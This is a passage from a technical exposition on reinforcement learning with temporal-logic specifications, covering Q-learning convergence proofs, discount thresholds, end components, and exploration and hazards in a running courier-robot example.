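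The machine needs a separate state for every set of transitions it may have recorded, so its size grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. The courier's product has only 20 possible transitions, but these form about a million sets, even if few of them can arise in a run. When the possible transitions are known in advance, a machine about the size of the Rabin automaton is enough.

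Learning in the new product is also hard. Most convergence proofs for average-reward algorithms assume that the MDP is communicating (every state is reachable from every other) or something similar, and a machine that remembers deviations breaks this assumption. Le and colleagues avoid the assumption by solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, they set the discount factor to 1 − 1/k and run a standard algorithm to find a policy within 1/k of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails only finitely often, and from some round onwards every policy it returns has the best possible average reward. This gives convergence for all LTL specifications without a parameter that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

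Kazemi and colleagues avoid the exponential machine by restricting specifications to absolute liveness properties, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. In a communicating environment, such a property has an optimal satisfaction probability of 0 or 1. They construct a reward machine that keeps the product communicating, so the learner needs no resets. Their method can also maximise a second average reward, such as the number of deliveries, among the policies that satisfy the specification. The courier's specification is outside this class because a single visit to the hazard violates it, but a weaker version, "dock infinitely often and, from some point on, never visit the hazard", is in the class.

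### How claims of guaranteed convergence fit together

In 2019 Bozkurt and colleagues presented an algorithm that is "guaranteed to converge" to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. Two years later Alur and colleagues, who cite that result, wrote that no known RL algorithm had convergence or PAC guarantees for maximising the satisfaction of a temporal-logic specification. The two statements are compatible because they treat the parameter differently.

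Bozkurt and colleagues prove that for every MDP there is a threshold γ′, which depends on the MDP, such that the algorithm finds an optimal policy with any γ above it. Alur and colleagues ask for an algorithm that converges on every MDP with all its settings fixed before the MDP is known. The two-discount scheme cannot do this, because for any fixed γ it fails in a courier environment with p below 1 − γ⁴. Kazemi and colleagues also note that the critical discount factor is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

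A lower bound on p can be enough to choose γ. An engineer who knows that p is at least 0.001 can set γ = 0.9999 for the courier and rely on the theorem, although learning will be slower. Without such a bound, the engineer might choose the same value but would have no proof that it is high enough.

Le and colleagues have since supplied the kind of algorithm that Alur and colleagues found missing, so the earlier remark no longer holds for convergence in the limit. However, the number of rounds needed is unknown, as the threshold for the discount factor was before. Suppose an engineer uses the same sequence of discounted problems for the courier with the simple reward of 1 at the dock, which happens to give the right policy under average rewards. The discount factor in round k is 1 − 1/k, which passes 0.99975 at about round 4,000. In every earlier round, "always short" has the highest discounted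 return.

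## What the convergence theorem for Q-learning proves

After a translation turns the formula into a discounted reward, the learner still has to find the policy with the highest return. Bozkurt and colleagues use Q-learning for this. A theorem from the early 1990s guarantees that Q-learning's estimates become exact in the limit for any finite MDP with discounted rewards, whether or not those rewards come from a temporal-logic formula.

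### The update and its conditions

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a available there. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and choosing optimally afterwards. The courier's product has 16 states, with two actions in each of its two dock states and one everywhere else, so its table has 18 entries. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, it updates one entry:

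Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in brackets is the target, and the step size α determines how far the entry moves towards it. In the two-discount scheme, γ_B takes the place of γ whenever s is accepting. The learner never estimates a transition probability, which is why the literature calls Q-learning model-free.

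Let Q* be the table of true optimal returns. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that every entry converges to its value in Q* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in the table. Christopher Watkins had shown in his 1989 doctoral thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.
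- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- The rewards are bounded.
- For each pair, the step sizes at its successive visits have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often (infinite visitation).

Watkins and Dayan call infinite visitation the most important condition, and add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

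The step-size condition requires the steps to shrink, but not too fast. A step size of 1/n at the n-th visit meets the condition and makes the entry the plain average of all the targets so far. With 1/n², the steps shrink too fast, and the first target keeps half of its weight however many others follow. With a constant step size of 0.1, the steps don't shrink, so the courier's entry for the alley would keep dropping by about a tenth at every visit to the hazard and then climbing back.

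Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, points out that Watkins and Dayan's proof implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance. This excludes most learners, because they use their experience to decide what to try next. Tsitsiklis removes the restriction by letting the learner choose the next state-action pair and step size based on everything that has happened so far, as long as it chooses before it sees the random outcome. He also allows unbounded rewards with finite variance. Later proofs include one in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) that relies on a single outside result.

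### Shrinking errors and averaged noise

Tsitsiklis separates what the learner would do if it knew the transition probabilities from the noise that sampling adds. A learner that knew them could replace every entry by its expected target,

(HQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and the sum runs over all next states s′. H is the Bellman operator, and Q* solves the Bellman equation Q = HQ. If no entry of a table is off by more than D, then no maximum over its entries is off by more than D, and neither is any average of such maxima. Multiplying by γ leaves an error of at most γD. H is therefore a contraction, a map that shrinks distances by a fixed factor below 1. It follows that Q* is the only solution of the Bellman equation and that repeated application of H approaches it from any starting table. With γ = 0.99999, which Bozkurt and colleagues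 used in their experiments, this argument guarantees only that the error halves every 69,000 applications or so.

The real learner sees one random next state instead of the average over all of them, so its target is the expected target plus noise with mean zero. The accumulated noise can be tracked by a number W that starts at 0 and follows the update W ← (1 − α)W + αn, where n is the noise at each visit. With step size 1/k at the k-th visit, W is the average of the noise so far and tends to 0 by the law of large numbers. A standard lemma extends this to all step sizes that meet the condition above, provided that the variance of the noise stays bounded. In the two-discount scheme, the variance is bounded if the table starts with values between 0 and 1, because every target then also lies between 0 and 1 and the noise never exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the general case, Tsitsiklis first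 has to prove that the estimates stay bounded.

The last step combines the two parts. Suppose that from some time onwards no entry is off by more than D. Each update then moves its entry towards a value that is off by at most γD, apart from noise. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, repeated updates shrink the old error towards 0, and the accumulated noise eventually stays below any positive level. So for any small δ > 0, there is a later time after which no entry is off by more than (γ + 2δ)D. If δ is small enough that γ + 2δ < 1, repeating the argument gives a sequence of error bounds that tends to 0. Each of these times exists with probability 1, but it varies from run to run, and the proof gives no upper limit on it.

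Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses a different method, which makes it easier to see what the estimates mean before they converge. They imagine each transition written on a card and the cards stacked in order. To simulate action a in state s, one goes down the stack to the first card that records this pair, uses it with probability equal to its step size, and otherwise discards it and moves on to the next such card. The chosen card gives the reward and the next state, and the simulation continues with the cards below it. Watkins and Dayan show that the entries after n transitions are exactly the optimal returns in this artificial process, and that the process approaches the real environment as the stack grows.

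If a courier has taken the short route a thousand times without meeting the hazard, none of its recorded transitions lead from the alley to the hazard. The Q-table then holds the correct returns for a process in which the short route carries no risk.

### What goes wrong without a discount factor

The sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues does not discount, and several later papers set γ = 1 in the two-discount scheme and keep only γ_B below 1. Both choices avoid the threshold for γ, but the contraction argument fails. With a factor of 1, the Bellman operator never increases the largest error but can leave it unchanged.

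When γ = 1, the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the initial state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent can't leave either one. The value of the accepting state must be 1. For the non-accepting state, the equation is V = V, so any number solves it. If that number is 2, the action that leads to the non-accepting state wrongly appears better.

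The courier's failed mode has the same defect. With γ = 1 and γ_B = 0.99, the equation holds if all the failed entries equal any one constant c. The correct value is 0. If c is 1, every entry in the table can be 1, and "short" and "long" tie. If c exceeds 1, "short" has a higher value than "long", because it is the only way into the failed mode.

Sampling does not move the learner away from such a solution, which is why Bozkurt and colleagues warn about starting every estimate at 1. If the courier's estimates all start at 1, the target at the dock is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1. Everywhere else, the target is the highest estimate for the next state, which is also 1, so the table never changes, however often the robot runs into the hazard.

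Xuan and colleagues also prove that the solution for a fixed policy is unique when either γ is below 1 or the value is set to 0 in every bottom strongly connected component of the induced Markov chain that contains no accepting state. Finding these components requires the transition graph, but *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) shows that starting the whole table at 0 is enough, because exact updates then leave the values in those components at 0. In the other states, a single update may not reduce the largest error, but a long enough sequence of updates does, because the discount γ_B in the accepting states gradually affects all the states that lead to them.

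Their bound on the error is very loose, because it contains the smallest transition probability raised to the power of the number of non-accepting states that still matter. For "always short" with γ_B = 0.99, counting only the states the policy can reach, the bound guarantees that the error halves within about 200 million updates, but it actually halves in about 125.

Both results concern exact updates for a fixed policy, whereas Q-learning uses samples and takes a maximum over actions. Starting the table at 0 is not always enough for Q-learning. For example, a robot at a gate can choose "wait", which leaves it where it is, or "go", which takes it to its goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise wrecks it. The goal has value 1, a wreck has value 0, and the step size at the n-th visit is 1/n.

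If the first "go" succeeds, its entry becomes 1. If the robot then waits once in the next episode, the entry for "wait" also becomes 1. Later attempts bring the entry for "go" down towards 0.5. But the entry for "wait" can never fall, because its target is the larger of the two entries at the gate and so is never below the entry itself. From then on, waiting appears to be the best choice, but a robot that always waits never reaches the goal. This example meets every condition of the theorem except discounting. With γ = 0.99, every further "wait" would pull the inflated entry down a little.

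### Termination time in place of a discount factor

"Wait" is an end component with a single state. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, study an agent that tries to reach a target. The agent never leaves a terminal state, and only some terminal states are targets. Chang and Bansal prove that undiscounted Q-learning converges if no end component contains a non-terminal state, which rules out traps like "wait". They fix the entries at 1 for targets and at 0 for the other terminal states, and start all the rest at 0.

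Under this assumption, no policy can avoid termination forever. If one could, its induced Markov chain would contain a set of non-terminal states that it never leaves, and those states with their actions would form an end component. Let T(s) be the maximum expected time to termination from s over all policies. T(s) is finite because, under every policy, the probability of terminating within as many steps as there are non-terminal states is at least some fixed positive number.

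The contraction comes from one inequality. Taking an action uses up one step, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. Now measure each error relative to T(s), and suppose that no error exceeds x · T(s). After an exact update, the error in s is at most x times the average of T over the next states, which is at most x(T(s) − 1). The relative error therefore shrinks by a factor of at most

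1 − 1/max T,

where max T is the largest T(s) among the non-terminal states. From here the proof continues as in the discounted case, with ever lower ceilings on the relative error. The learner does not need to know T, which appears only in the proof.

The theorem applies to the courier with the sink scheme and ζ = 0.99. The sink is the target, and the failed states are terminal with value 0. The engineer can fix these values without knowing anything about the environment, because the automaton never leaves its "failed" mode. At every visit to the dock, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of moving to the sink, so it cannot circulate forever. The slowest policy, "always long", takes an expected 600 steps from c₁, the worst starting state. The relative error shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 1/600, or about 0.998. Any ζ gives the right policy for the courier, so undiscounted Q-learning provably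 learns the long route for every positive p, without a threshold for γ.

Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that undiscounted Q-learning converges if every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, and Watkins and Dayan had sketched a similar result. To apply the theorem to reachability, one can merge all terminal states into a single absorbing state and give a reward of 1 for entering it through a target. The expected total reward is then the probability of reaching a target. Under Chang and Bansal's assumption, every policy reaches the absorbing state, so the estimates converge by Tsitsiklis's theorem. Chang and Bansal's claim that their algorithm is the first model-free one with an asymptotic guarantee for reachability is therefore too strong. They object that the older analysis needs a policy that reaches the target with certainty, but the absorbing state does not have to be the target.

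Chang and Bansal do add an explicit contraction factor and a proof for a faster variant. The variant stores a whole episode and then applies the updates in reverse order, so a single pass can carry information about the outcome back to the start. The usual proof does not cover this variant because, when the learner replays an early step, the table already reflects later steps of the same episode, and the noise no longer has mean zero given the table. Chang and Bansal therefore compare each target with the one computed from the table as it stood before the replay. The two targets differ by at most the sum of the step sizes in the episode, which tends to 0.

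### Collapsing end components without the transition graph

Chang and Bansal remark that every MDP can be reduced to their case by collapsing each maximal end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it. This does not change the probability of reaching the target, since an agent inside the component can reach any of its exits with certainty. At the gate, this removes the action "wait" and leaves "go".

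Collapsing the end components requires knowing the transition graph. The learner that Chang and Bansal describe knows the states, the actions available in each and the initial state, but it knows nothing about P, including which transitions are possible. The reduction therefore proves that an equivalent MDP without end components exists, but it does not give the learner a way to find it. In the experiments, three of the nine test models contained end components among the non-terminal states, and Chang and Bansal collapsed these components before training. They conclude that handling arbitrary MDPs is the most pressing next step.

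A learner could try to infer the graph from the transitions it has seen. In the courier's original product, before the first visit to the hazard, the dock, the alley and the corridor would look like one end component. Collapsing it would remove the choice between the short and the long route, the only decision in the task. To conclude that a transition is impossible and not just rare, the learner would need a lower bound on p_min. It would also need more memory, because the number of possible transitions can grow with the square of the number of states, while the table grows only linearly. The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues and the method of Le and colleagues handle end components, but both estimate a model.

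The problem does not arise in the courier example because its only non-accepting trap comes from the automaton. If the robot could also park in c₃ indefinitely, parking there would form an end component among the non-terminal states, and Chang and Bansal's theorem would apply only after that component was collapsed.

### Estimates, greedy policy and behaviour policy

The theorems of Watkins and Dayan and of Tsitsiklis prove that the estimates in the Q-table converge. Proving that the policy converges asymptotically requires a further argument.

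The greedy policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state. Since the table is finite, there is a smallest gap between the true value of the best action in a state and that of a strictly worse one. Once every entry is off by less than half that gap, the greedy policy picks only actions that are best according to Q*. With discounting, any such policy has the highest possible return. The greedy policy therefore becomes optimal after finitely many steps, even though the estimates may never reach their limits.

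Without discounting, a policy that is greedy with respect to the true values may not be optimal. At the gate, both actions have a true value of 0.5, because a robot that waits can still go later. A greedy policy may break the tie in favour of "wait" every time and never reach the goal. Chang and Bansal therefore need their assumption a second time, to ensure that a greedy policy is optimal.

The gap between two actions' values in Q* can be much smaller than the difference in return between always taking one and always taking the other. With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, the returns of "always long" and "always short" from the dock differ by about 0.05. But the Q* entry for "short" is the return from one short trip followed by optimal choices, which is 0.9523, against 0.9528 for "long". The learned entries therefore have to be accurate to within about 0.0003 to ensure that the greedy policy is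 right.

The behaviour policy is the one the learner follows during training. A common choice is the ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a courier whose greedy policy is already "always long" still takes the short route on 5 per cent of its departures from the dock. It meets the hazard after 20,000 departures on average, and its probability of avoiding the hazard for 100,000 departures is about 0.7 per cent. Over an infinite run, that probability is 0 for any fixed ε above 0, so the behaviour policy has satisfaction probability 0 throughout, while the greedy policy has satisfaction probability 1.

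Q-learning can learn a good policy while following a bad one, because its update target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whether or not the learner takes that action next. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal set ε to 1, so the behaviour policy was completely random throughout. They state that their guarantee covers the greedy policies and would fail for a behaviour policy with a fixed ε. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that keeps exploring in service, and an engineer who wants the guaranteed policy has to switch exploration off at some point.

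### Rate, stopping time and the policy at step n

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it would still hold if the greedy policy were wrong for the first trillion steps. Tsitsiklis named the convergence rate as a subject for further research. The contraction factors do not provide a rate either, because they apply to exact updates. A learner that updates from samples must also visit every state-action pair often enough and average out the noise.

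The theorem also does not provide a stopping time. Chang and Bansal's pseudocode stops after the first episode in which every entry changes by less than a chosen amount η, but small changes do not imply small errors. With step size 1/n, the n-th update of an entry changes it by at most 1/n, so the changes become small even if the estimates are still far off. The rule can also stop the algorithm after one episode. If the first episode ends in a terminal state that is not a target, every target value in it is 0, no entry changes, and the algorithm returns a table of zeros. The convergence theorem assumes that the updates continue forever, without this rule. In the experiments, Chang and Bansal stopped their algorithm when its error had stayed below 0.001 at three successive checkpoints, which requires already knowing the correct values.

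The algorithm of Bozkurt and colleagues runs for a chosen number of steps and then returns the greedy policy. The theorem gives no guarantee about that policy, and the policies before it need not have improved steadily. For the courier, one can estimate the risk by assuming that the table matches the frequencies the robot has observed. With γ = 0.9999, the greedy policy then takes the short route if the robot has met the hazard on fewer than about 0.04 per cent of its short trips. The probability of this is about 20 per cent after 3,000 short trips and about 1 per cent after 10,000. In those cases, the learner returns a policy with satisfaction probability 0. The calculation uses p = 0.001, a value the learner is not given. If p were 0.0005, the long route would still have the higher return, but the probability that the greedy policy takes the short one after 10,000 short trips would be more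 than 25 per cent.

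## Infinite visitation, reachability and exploration

The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the learner tries every state-action pair infinitely often. With a temporal-logic specification, these are the pairs of the product MDP, so the learner must keep trying every action in every combination of environment state and automaton state. The courier has 18 such pairs, nine in mode "ok" and nine in mode "failed", so the robot must leave the dock by each route and pass through the hazard infinitely often in each mode.

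Whether infinite visitation happens depends on both the behaviour policy and the environment. The engineer chooses the behaviour policy but does not know the environment's transition probabilities.

### Conditions that guarantee infinite visitation

Chang and Bansal derive infinite visitation from four conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions.
- Every state is reachable from the initial state.
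- The learner follows an ε-greedy policy with a fixed ε above 0.
- Every episode ends with probability 1, and the next one starts in the initial state.

The paper cites a survey for the derivation, which is short. For any state-action pair (s, a), some path of at most |S| − 1 transitions leads from the initial state to s, where |S| is the number of states. At each step, the ε-greedy policy picks the next action on the path with probability at least ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, whatever the table contains. The environment then makes the corresponding transition with probability at least p_min. Each episode therefore has at least some fixed probability q > 0 of reaching s and trying a there.

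Each episode visits the pair with probability at least q whatever happened before, even though the episodes are not independent, because the table changes from one to the next. The probability of missing the pair in n successive episodes is therefore at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to 0. The same holds if the count starts at any later episode, so the pair is visited infinitely often with probability 1. Since there are only finitely many pairs, with probability 1 they are all visited infinitely often.

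The fourth condition involves end components. Random exploration gets stuck only in a set of states that no action leaves, so Chang and Bansal are too strict when they write that an end component among the non-terminal states would trap the ε-greedy learner forever. At the gate, "wait" forms an end component, but a robot that sometimes acts at random will eventually go. The action "wait" still breaks the convergence proof, because the contraction fails.

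A time limit also makes every episode end, but then each pair must be reachable within the limit. Suppose the courier's episodes last five steps. A robot that takes the long route gets as far as c₅ and never takes the sixth step, back to the dock. If the table starts at 0, the entry for c₅ stays at 0, and the learner values the long route as if it ended at c₅. It converges to "always short", however many episodes it runs and whatever the discount factor. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal set the limit at ten times the number of states outside the target, which is long enough for any path without repeated states.

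### Traps, unreachable states and jumps

If a robot learning without resets falls down a stairwell and cannot get out, it never again tries anything elsewhere. Palasamudram and colleagues let the learner end a simulation when it seems to be trapped. The learner stops if it has returned to a state it visited before, the transitions seen so far form an end component around that state, and it has tried the actions inside the component often enough that it would probably have seen a way out if there were one. The number of tries required depends on a guess at p_min.

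Unreachable product states are common and mostly harmless. If the courier's automaton had a third mode, "just left the dock", the product would have 24 states, but the robot could reach only 16 of them. For example, it can't be in c₃ and have just left the dock. No learner can try an action in the other eight states even once, so the assumption fails for the full product. Chang and Bansal discard such states. The learner doesn't need to know which ones they are, because updating a reachable entry uses only reachable entries. The theorem then applies to the reachable part, but it gives no guarantee for a robot later started in a state outside it.

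The jumps of a limit-deterministic automaton are harder to deal with. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2022) gives the example F(G a ∨ G F b), which means "eventually, either a holds forever or b recurs forever". The automaton in this example has one accepting state for each alternative, and a run that visits one of them can never visit the other. A single run therefore tests at most one alternative, even in a communicating environment.

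Random exploration also makes the jump come early. With four moves, one jump and ε = 0.1, the learner jumps with probability at least 0.02 at every step where the automaton allows it. The probability that it has not jumped after 200 such steps is at most about 1.8 per cent. With resets, the learner still tries the pairs further out infinitely often, but most episodes never reach them.

### Exploration that fades

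Many learners lower the exploration rate over time so that their behaviour approaches the greedy policy. Suppose the learner acts at random with probability ε_k at the k-th visit to a state. If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite and the learner visits the state infinitely often, then with probability 1 it tries every action there infinitely often. If the sum is finite, then with probability 1 the learner makes only finitely many random choices in that state and eventually follows only the greedy policy there. Both statements follow from the Borel–Cantelli lemmas.

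The rate ε_k = 1/k therefore decays slowly enough, but 1/k² decays too fast. Suppose the courier's table starts at 0, ties go to "short", and a reset follows every visit to the hazard. Until the robot has tried "long", the greedy choice is "short", so it takes the long route at its k-th departure only if it explores and randomly picks "long". With the rate 1/k², there is about a 36 per cent chance that this never happens and the robot never learns where the long route leads.

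Because this rate depends on the visits to each state separately, the condition extends from each state to its possible next states. The learner visits the initial state in every episode, so it tries every action there infinitely often and reaches every possible next state infinitely often. The same argument applies to each of those states, and so on through the reachable part of the product.

Programmers often use a single rate ε_n throughout episode n instead, which requires a stricter condition. If the learner can try a pair only after m exploratory choices in the same episode, the probability of doing so is proportional to ε_n^m, and the sum of ε_n^m over all episodes must be infinite. The rate 1/n satisfies this for m = 1 but not for m = 2, so the learner may visit a pair that is two exploratory choices away only finitely often. The rate 1/(1 + ln n) satisfies it for every m, but decays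 so slowly that it is still about 7 per cent after a million episodes.

### A single run without resets

No exploration rule can satisfy the assumption for the courier in a single run without resets. To try "short" infinitely often in mode "ok", the robot would have to avoid the hazard each time, which has probability 0 for every p above 0. So with probability 1, the robot tries "short" in mode "ok" only finitely often. Either it stops choosing "short" at some point, or it meets the hazard and the automaton moves to "failed" for good. In the second case, all nine pairs in mode "ok" get only finitely many visits.

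The robot makes 1,000 short trips on average before this happens, but the hazard never affects the dock's entry for "short". On the fatal trip, the learner updates that entry when the robot enters the alley, and lowers the alley's entry one step later, when the robot reaches the hazard. The lower value could affect the entry for "short" only on another short trip in mode "ok", and the robot never makes one. The robot could therefore have learned the same two dock entries in an alley without a hazard, where the short route has the higher return for every discount factor below 1.

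*Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) notes that papers on learning without resets often require a communicating MDP, while in the episodic setting it is enough that every state is reachable from the initial one. The courier's product meets only the weaker reachability requirement.

### Resets and imagined automaton states

A reset puts the environment back in s₀ and the automaton back in q₀. With a fixed ε and episodes of at least nine steps, the courier's product then meets all the conditions for infinite visitation. The pair that takes longest to try is c₅ in mode "failed", because the robot first has to go through the hazard. A reset is one function call in a simulator, but someone may have to carry a physical robot back to its starting point, or replace it if the hazard has destroyed it.

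The courier survives the hazard and goes on to the dock, so only the automaton needs resetting. The program can set the automaton's variable from "failed" back to "ok" and continue. This is valid for learning because a Q-learning update needs only a next state drawn with the right probabilities, however the learner reached the current state. The reset does not undo the violation in the actual run.

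*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) takes this further with a method called counterfactual imagining. When the robot takes action a in environment state s and arrives in s′, the algorithm considers every automaton state q. For each q, it computes where the automaton would have gone on reading the label of s and what reward the robot would have received, then updates the entry for a in (s, q). Each real transition therefore updates one entry per automaton state.

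The guarantee still holds because the random part of the product's transition depends only on s and a, so the imagined transitions have the right probabilities. Q-learning also does not require the learner to follow the policy it is learning about.

For ordinary actions, the learner now only has to try every state-action pair of the environment infinitely often, whatever mode the automaton is in. The courier's environment is communicating, so a single ε-greedy run without resets does this. After the first hazard, every further short trip in mode "failed" also updates the entry for "short" in mode "ok", and the lower value of the alley finally reaches the dock. Shao and Kwiatkowska do not claim this for continuing runs, since both of their algorithms start each episode in the initial product state, but it follows from the theorem for this example. The method does not help if the environment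 itself contains a trap.

Their experiments measure how quickly the learner converges. On an icy 8 × 8 grid, where the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, it had to keep visiting one of two camps without falling into a hole. With imagined transitions, the learner reached the optimal policy after around 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods were barely starting to converge after 1.2 million. The extra updates require some computation. In a larger office environment, six million training steps took 206 seconds with imagined transitions alone. When Shao and Kwiatkowska added a reward that grows with the number of accepting visits, the same number of steps took 236 seconds, but the learner converged after 27.5 seconds. With that reward but no imagined transitions, it converged after 96.8 seconds. All runs used a constant step size of 0.1, which the convergence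 theorem does not cover, so the results do not test the guarantee.

### Specifications that allow a fresh start

For learning without resets, Kazemi and colleagues assume a communicating environment in their 2022 paper and restrict the specification to absolute liveness properties, which still hold when any finite beginning is added to a run that satisfies them. In every automaton state, they add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and incurs a penalty. The product is then communicating, because the robot can get from one product state to another by going to s₀ in the environment, resetting the automaton, and following any path from the initial product state to the desired one.

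The restriction is necessary because a reset erases the automaton's record of the past. Suppose the courier could go through the hazard once to reach a second dock, which it could then revisit every two steps. One reset would erase the record of the hazard, and one penalty does not change an average over infinitely many steps. With a reward of 1 per visit to a dock, the courier would receive an average reward of 1/2 per step there, compared with 1/6 on the long route, even though it had violated the specification. This cannot happen with an absolute liveness property, because if the run after the last reset satisfies the property, so does the whole run.

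The courier's specification qualifies only if it is weakened to allow any finite number of hazards. That may be acceptable for a muddy patch, but not for a flight of stairs with people on it.

The penalty must also be large enough to deter policies that make the robot reset forever. The proof requires it to exceed 1/f, where f is a lower bound on how often such policies reset in the long run. This threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues used a penalty of 1 for eight of their ten test models, but 150 for one.

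They also tested older methods without resets. For each model and method, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained the learner for 10 million steps with each. For many models, no combination worked for the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues or the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues. The new method reached satisfaction probability 1 with at least one combination on every model. Once they allowed resets, hand-tuned versions of the older methods also learned optimal policies, which they confirmed with a model checker. The older methods had therefore failed because they lacked resets, as the theory predicts. Even for the new method, though, one successful combination in 200 is a weak result for an engineer who cannot check the policy against the true model.

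### Hazards during learning

Resets make infinite visitation possible, but they do not make learning safe. The courier has to visit the state (hazard, ok) infinitely often. More generally, suppose a state-action pair leads to a hazard with some fixed probability h > 0. The outcomes of successive tries are independent, so a learner that tries the pair infinitely often reaches the hazard infinitely often with probability 1. The expected number of hazards after n tries is hn. A learner that satisfies the theorem's assumption therefore causes infinitely many hazards, even if its greedy policy has long been perfectly safe.

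Fading exploration makes these hazards less frequent over time. Suppose the courier's greedy policy is "always long" from the start, and the robot explores at its k-th departure with probability 1/k. In its first million departures, it makes about seven short trips, and the expected number of hazards is 0.007. That number reaches 1 only after roughly e²⁰⁰⁰ departures. Such a robot is safe in practice, but it can learn almost nothing about a one-in-a-thousand risk from seven short trips.

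With γ = 0.9999, the courier needs about 10,000 short trips before the risk of ending up with the wrong route falls to about 1 per cent. The learner has no other source of information about the alley, so it meets ten hazards on average over those trips under any exploration schedule. A shield that blocked the short route would prevent the hazards, but the theorem would then apply only to the MDP without the blocked action. In a simulator, hazards do no harm, but the theorem then applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, not the real alley's.

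### How rarely random exploration reaches a state

Infinite visitation says nothing about how long the learner waits between visits. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that one simulation includes the rarest transition:

(μp/|A|)^|S|.

Here μ is the probability of acting at random at each step, and p is the current guess at p_min. The bound is valid once p ≤ p_min. It uses the same path argument as infinite visitation. Reaching the right state takes at most |S| − 1 steps, and one more step makes the transition. In the worst case, each step requires a particular random action, with probability μ/|A|, and then a transition of probability p.

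With μ = 0.1, p = 0.1, four actions and ten states, the bound is 0.0025¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. At a billion simulations per second, a transition that rare would occur about once in three billion years.

Most MDPs are far from this worst case. For the courier with μ = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁹, but if the greedy policy is "always long", about one departure in 20,000 leads to the hazard. To get there, the robot needs one exploratory choice and one rare transition, whereas the bound allows for 16 of each.

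The worst case that the bound permits occurs in a chain of ten states. In each state, the action "forward" leads to the next state with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the episode in failure. The other three actions, all called "quit", end the episode at once with a modest chance of success. If the greedy policy quits in every state, the learner advances from each state with probability 0.1/4 × 0.1 = 0.0025. The probability that it makes all ten transitions in one episode is therefore 0.0025¹⁰, even though the chain meets every condition for infinite visitation.

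One of the two causes is the environment, in which even a robot that always goes forward makes all ten transitions with probability only 10⁻¹⁰. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows all the transition probabilities needs at least 1/P episodes on average to try a state-action pair, where P is the highest probability with which any policy tries that pair in one episode. For "forward" in the tenth state, that is a billion episodes. However, a state that every policy reaches with probability at most 10⁻⁹ affects the satisfaction probability by at most 10⁻⁹, so a nearly optimal policy can ignore it. The convergence theorem still requires infinitely many visits to such states.

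The other cause is the exploration rule, which contributes a factor of 0.025¹⁰, about 10⁻¹⁶. Exploration this rare can keep the learner from finding the best policy. Suppose "forward" always succeeds, and from the tenth state it leads to the target. Quitting reaches the target with probability 0.5 in the first state, 0.45 in the second, and so on down to 0.05 in the tenth. The best policy always goes forward and reaches the target with certainty. But until the learner has reached the end of the chain, going forward appears worse than quitting in every state. As long as the greedy policy quits everywhere, an episode reaches the end with probability about 10⁻¹⁶, and the greedy policy succeeds only half the time.

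Exploration can instead be directed at the pairs that still lack samples. CovGame, an algorithm by Al-Marjani and colleagues, repeatedly gives those pairs artificial rewards and uses an RL algorithm to learn policies that reach them. In the chain where "forward" always succeeds, those rewards would lie further along and draw the learner towards the end.

### What a finite record can show

Infinite visitation is a property of the whole infinite run, so no finite count of visits can confirm it. A learner that has visited every state-action pair 10,000 times may never try one of them again. An engineer who has read the learner's code can rule out the exploration rule as a cause, leaving only uncertainty about the environment.

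If a transition has probability q, the learner misses it in n tries of the state-action pair with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Palasamudram and colleagues use this to decide when a set of states counts as closed. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, about 4,600 tries of a pair leave at most a 1 per cent chance of missing a particular transition out of the set. Without such a lower bound, a transition could have probability 1/(100n), and the learner would miss it in n tries about 99 per cent of the time, however large n is. That transition might lead into a trap, or to a part of the environment that the learner has never seen.

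The algorithm starts by guessing that p_min is 1/2 and halves the guess at every stage. For the courier, whose p_min is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards, but nothing in the data shows that this happens at stage 10. The assumption must rest on knowledge of the exploration rule and the transition graph. A simulator's source code can supply both, but for a physical robot the transition graph is unknown.

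## Guarantees after a finite number of samples

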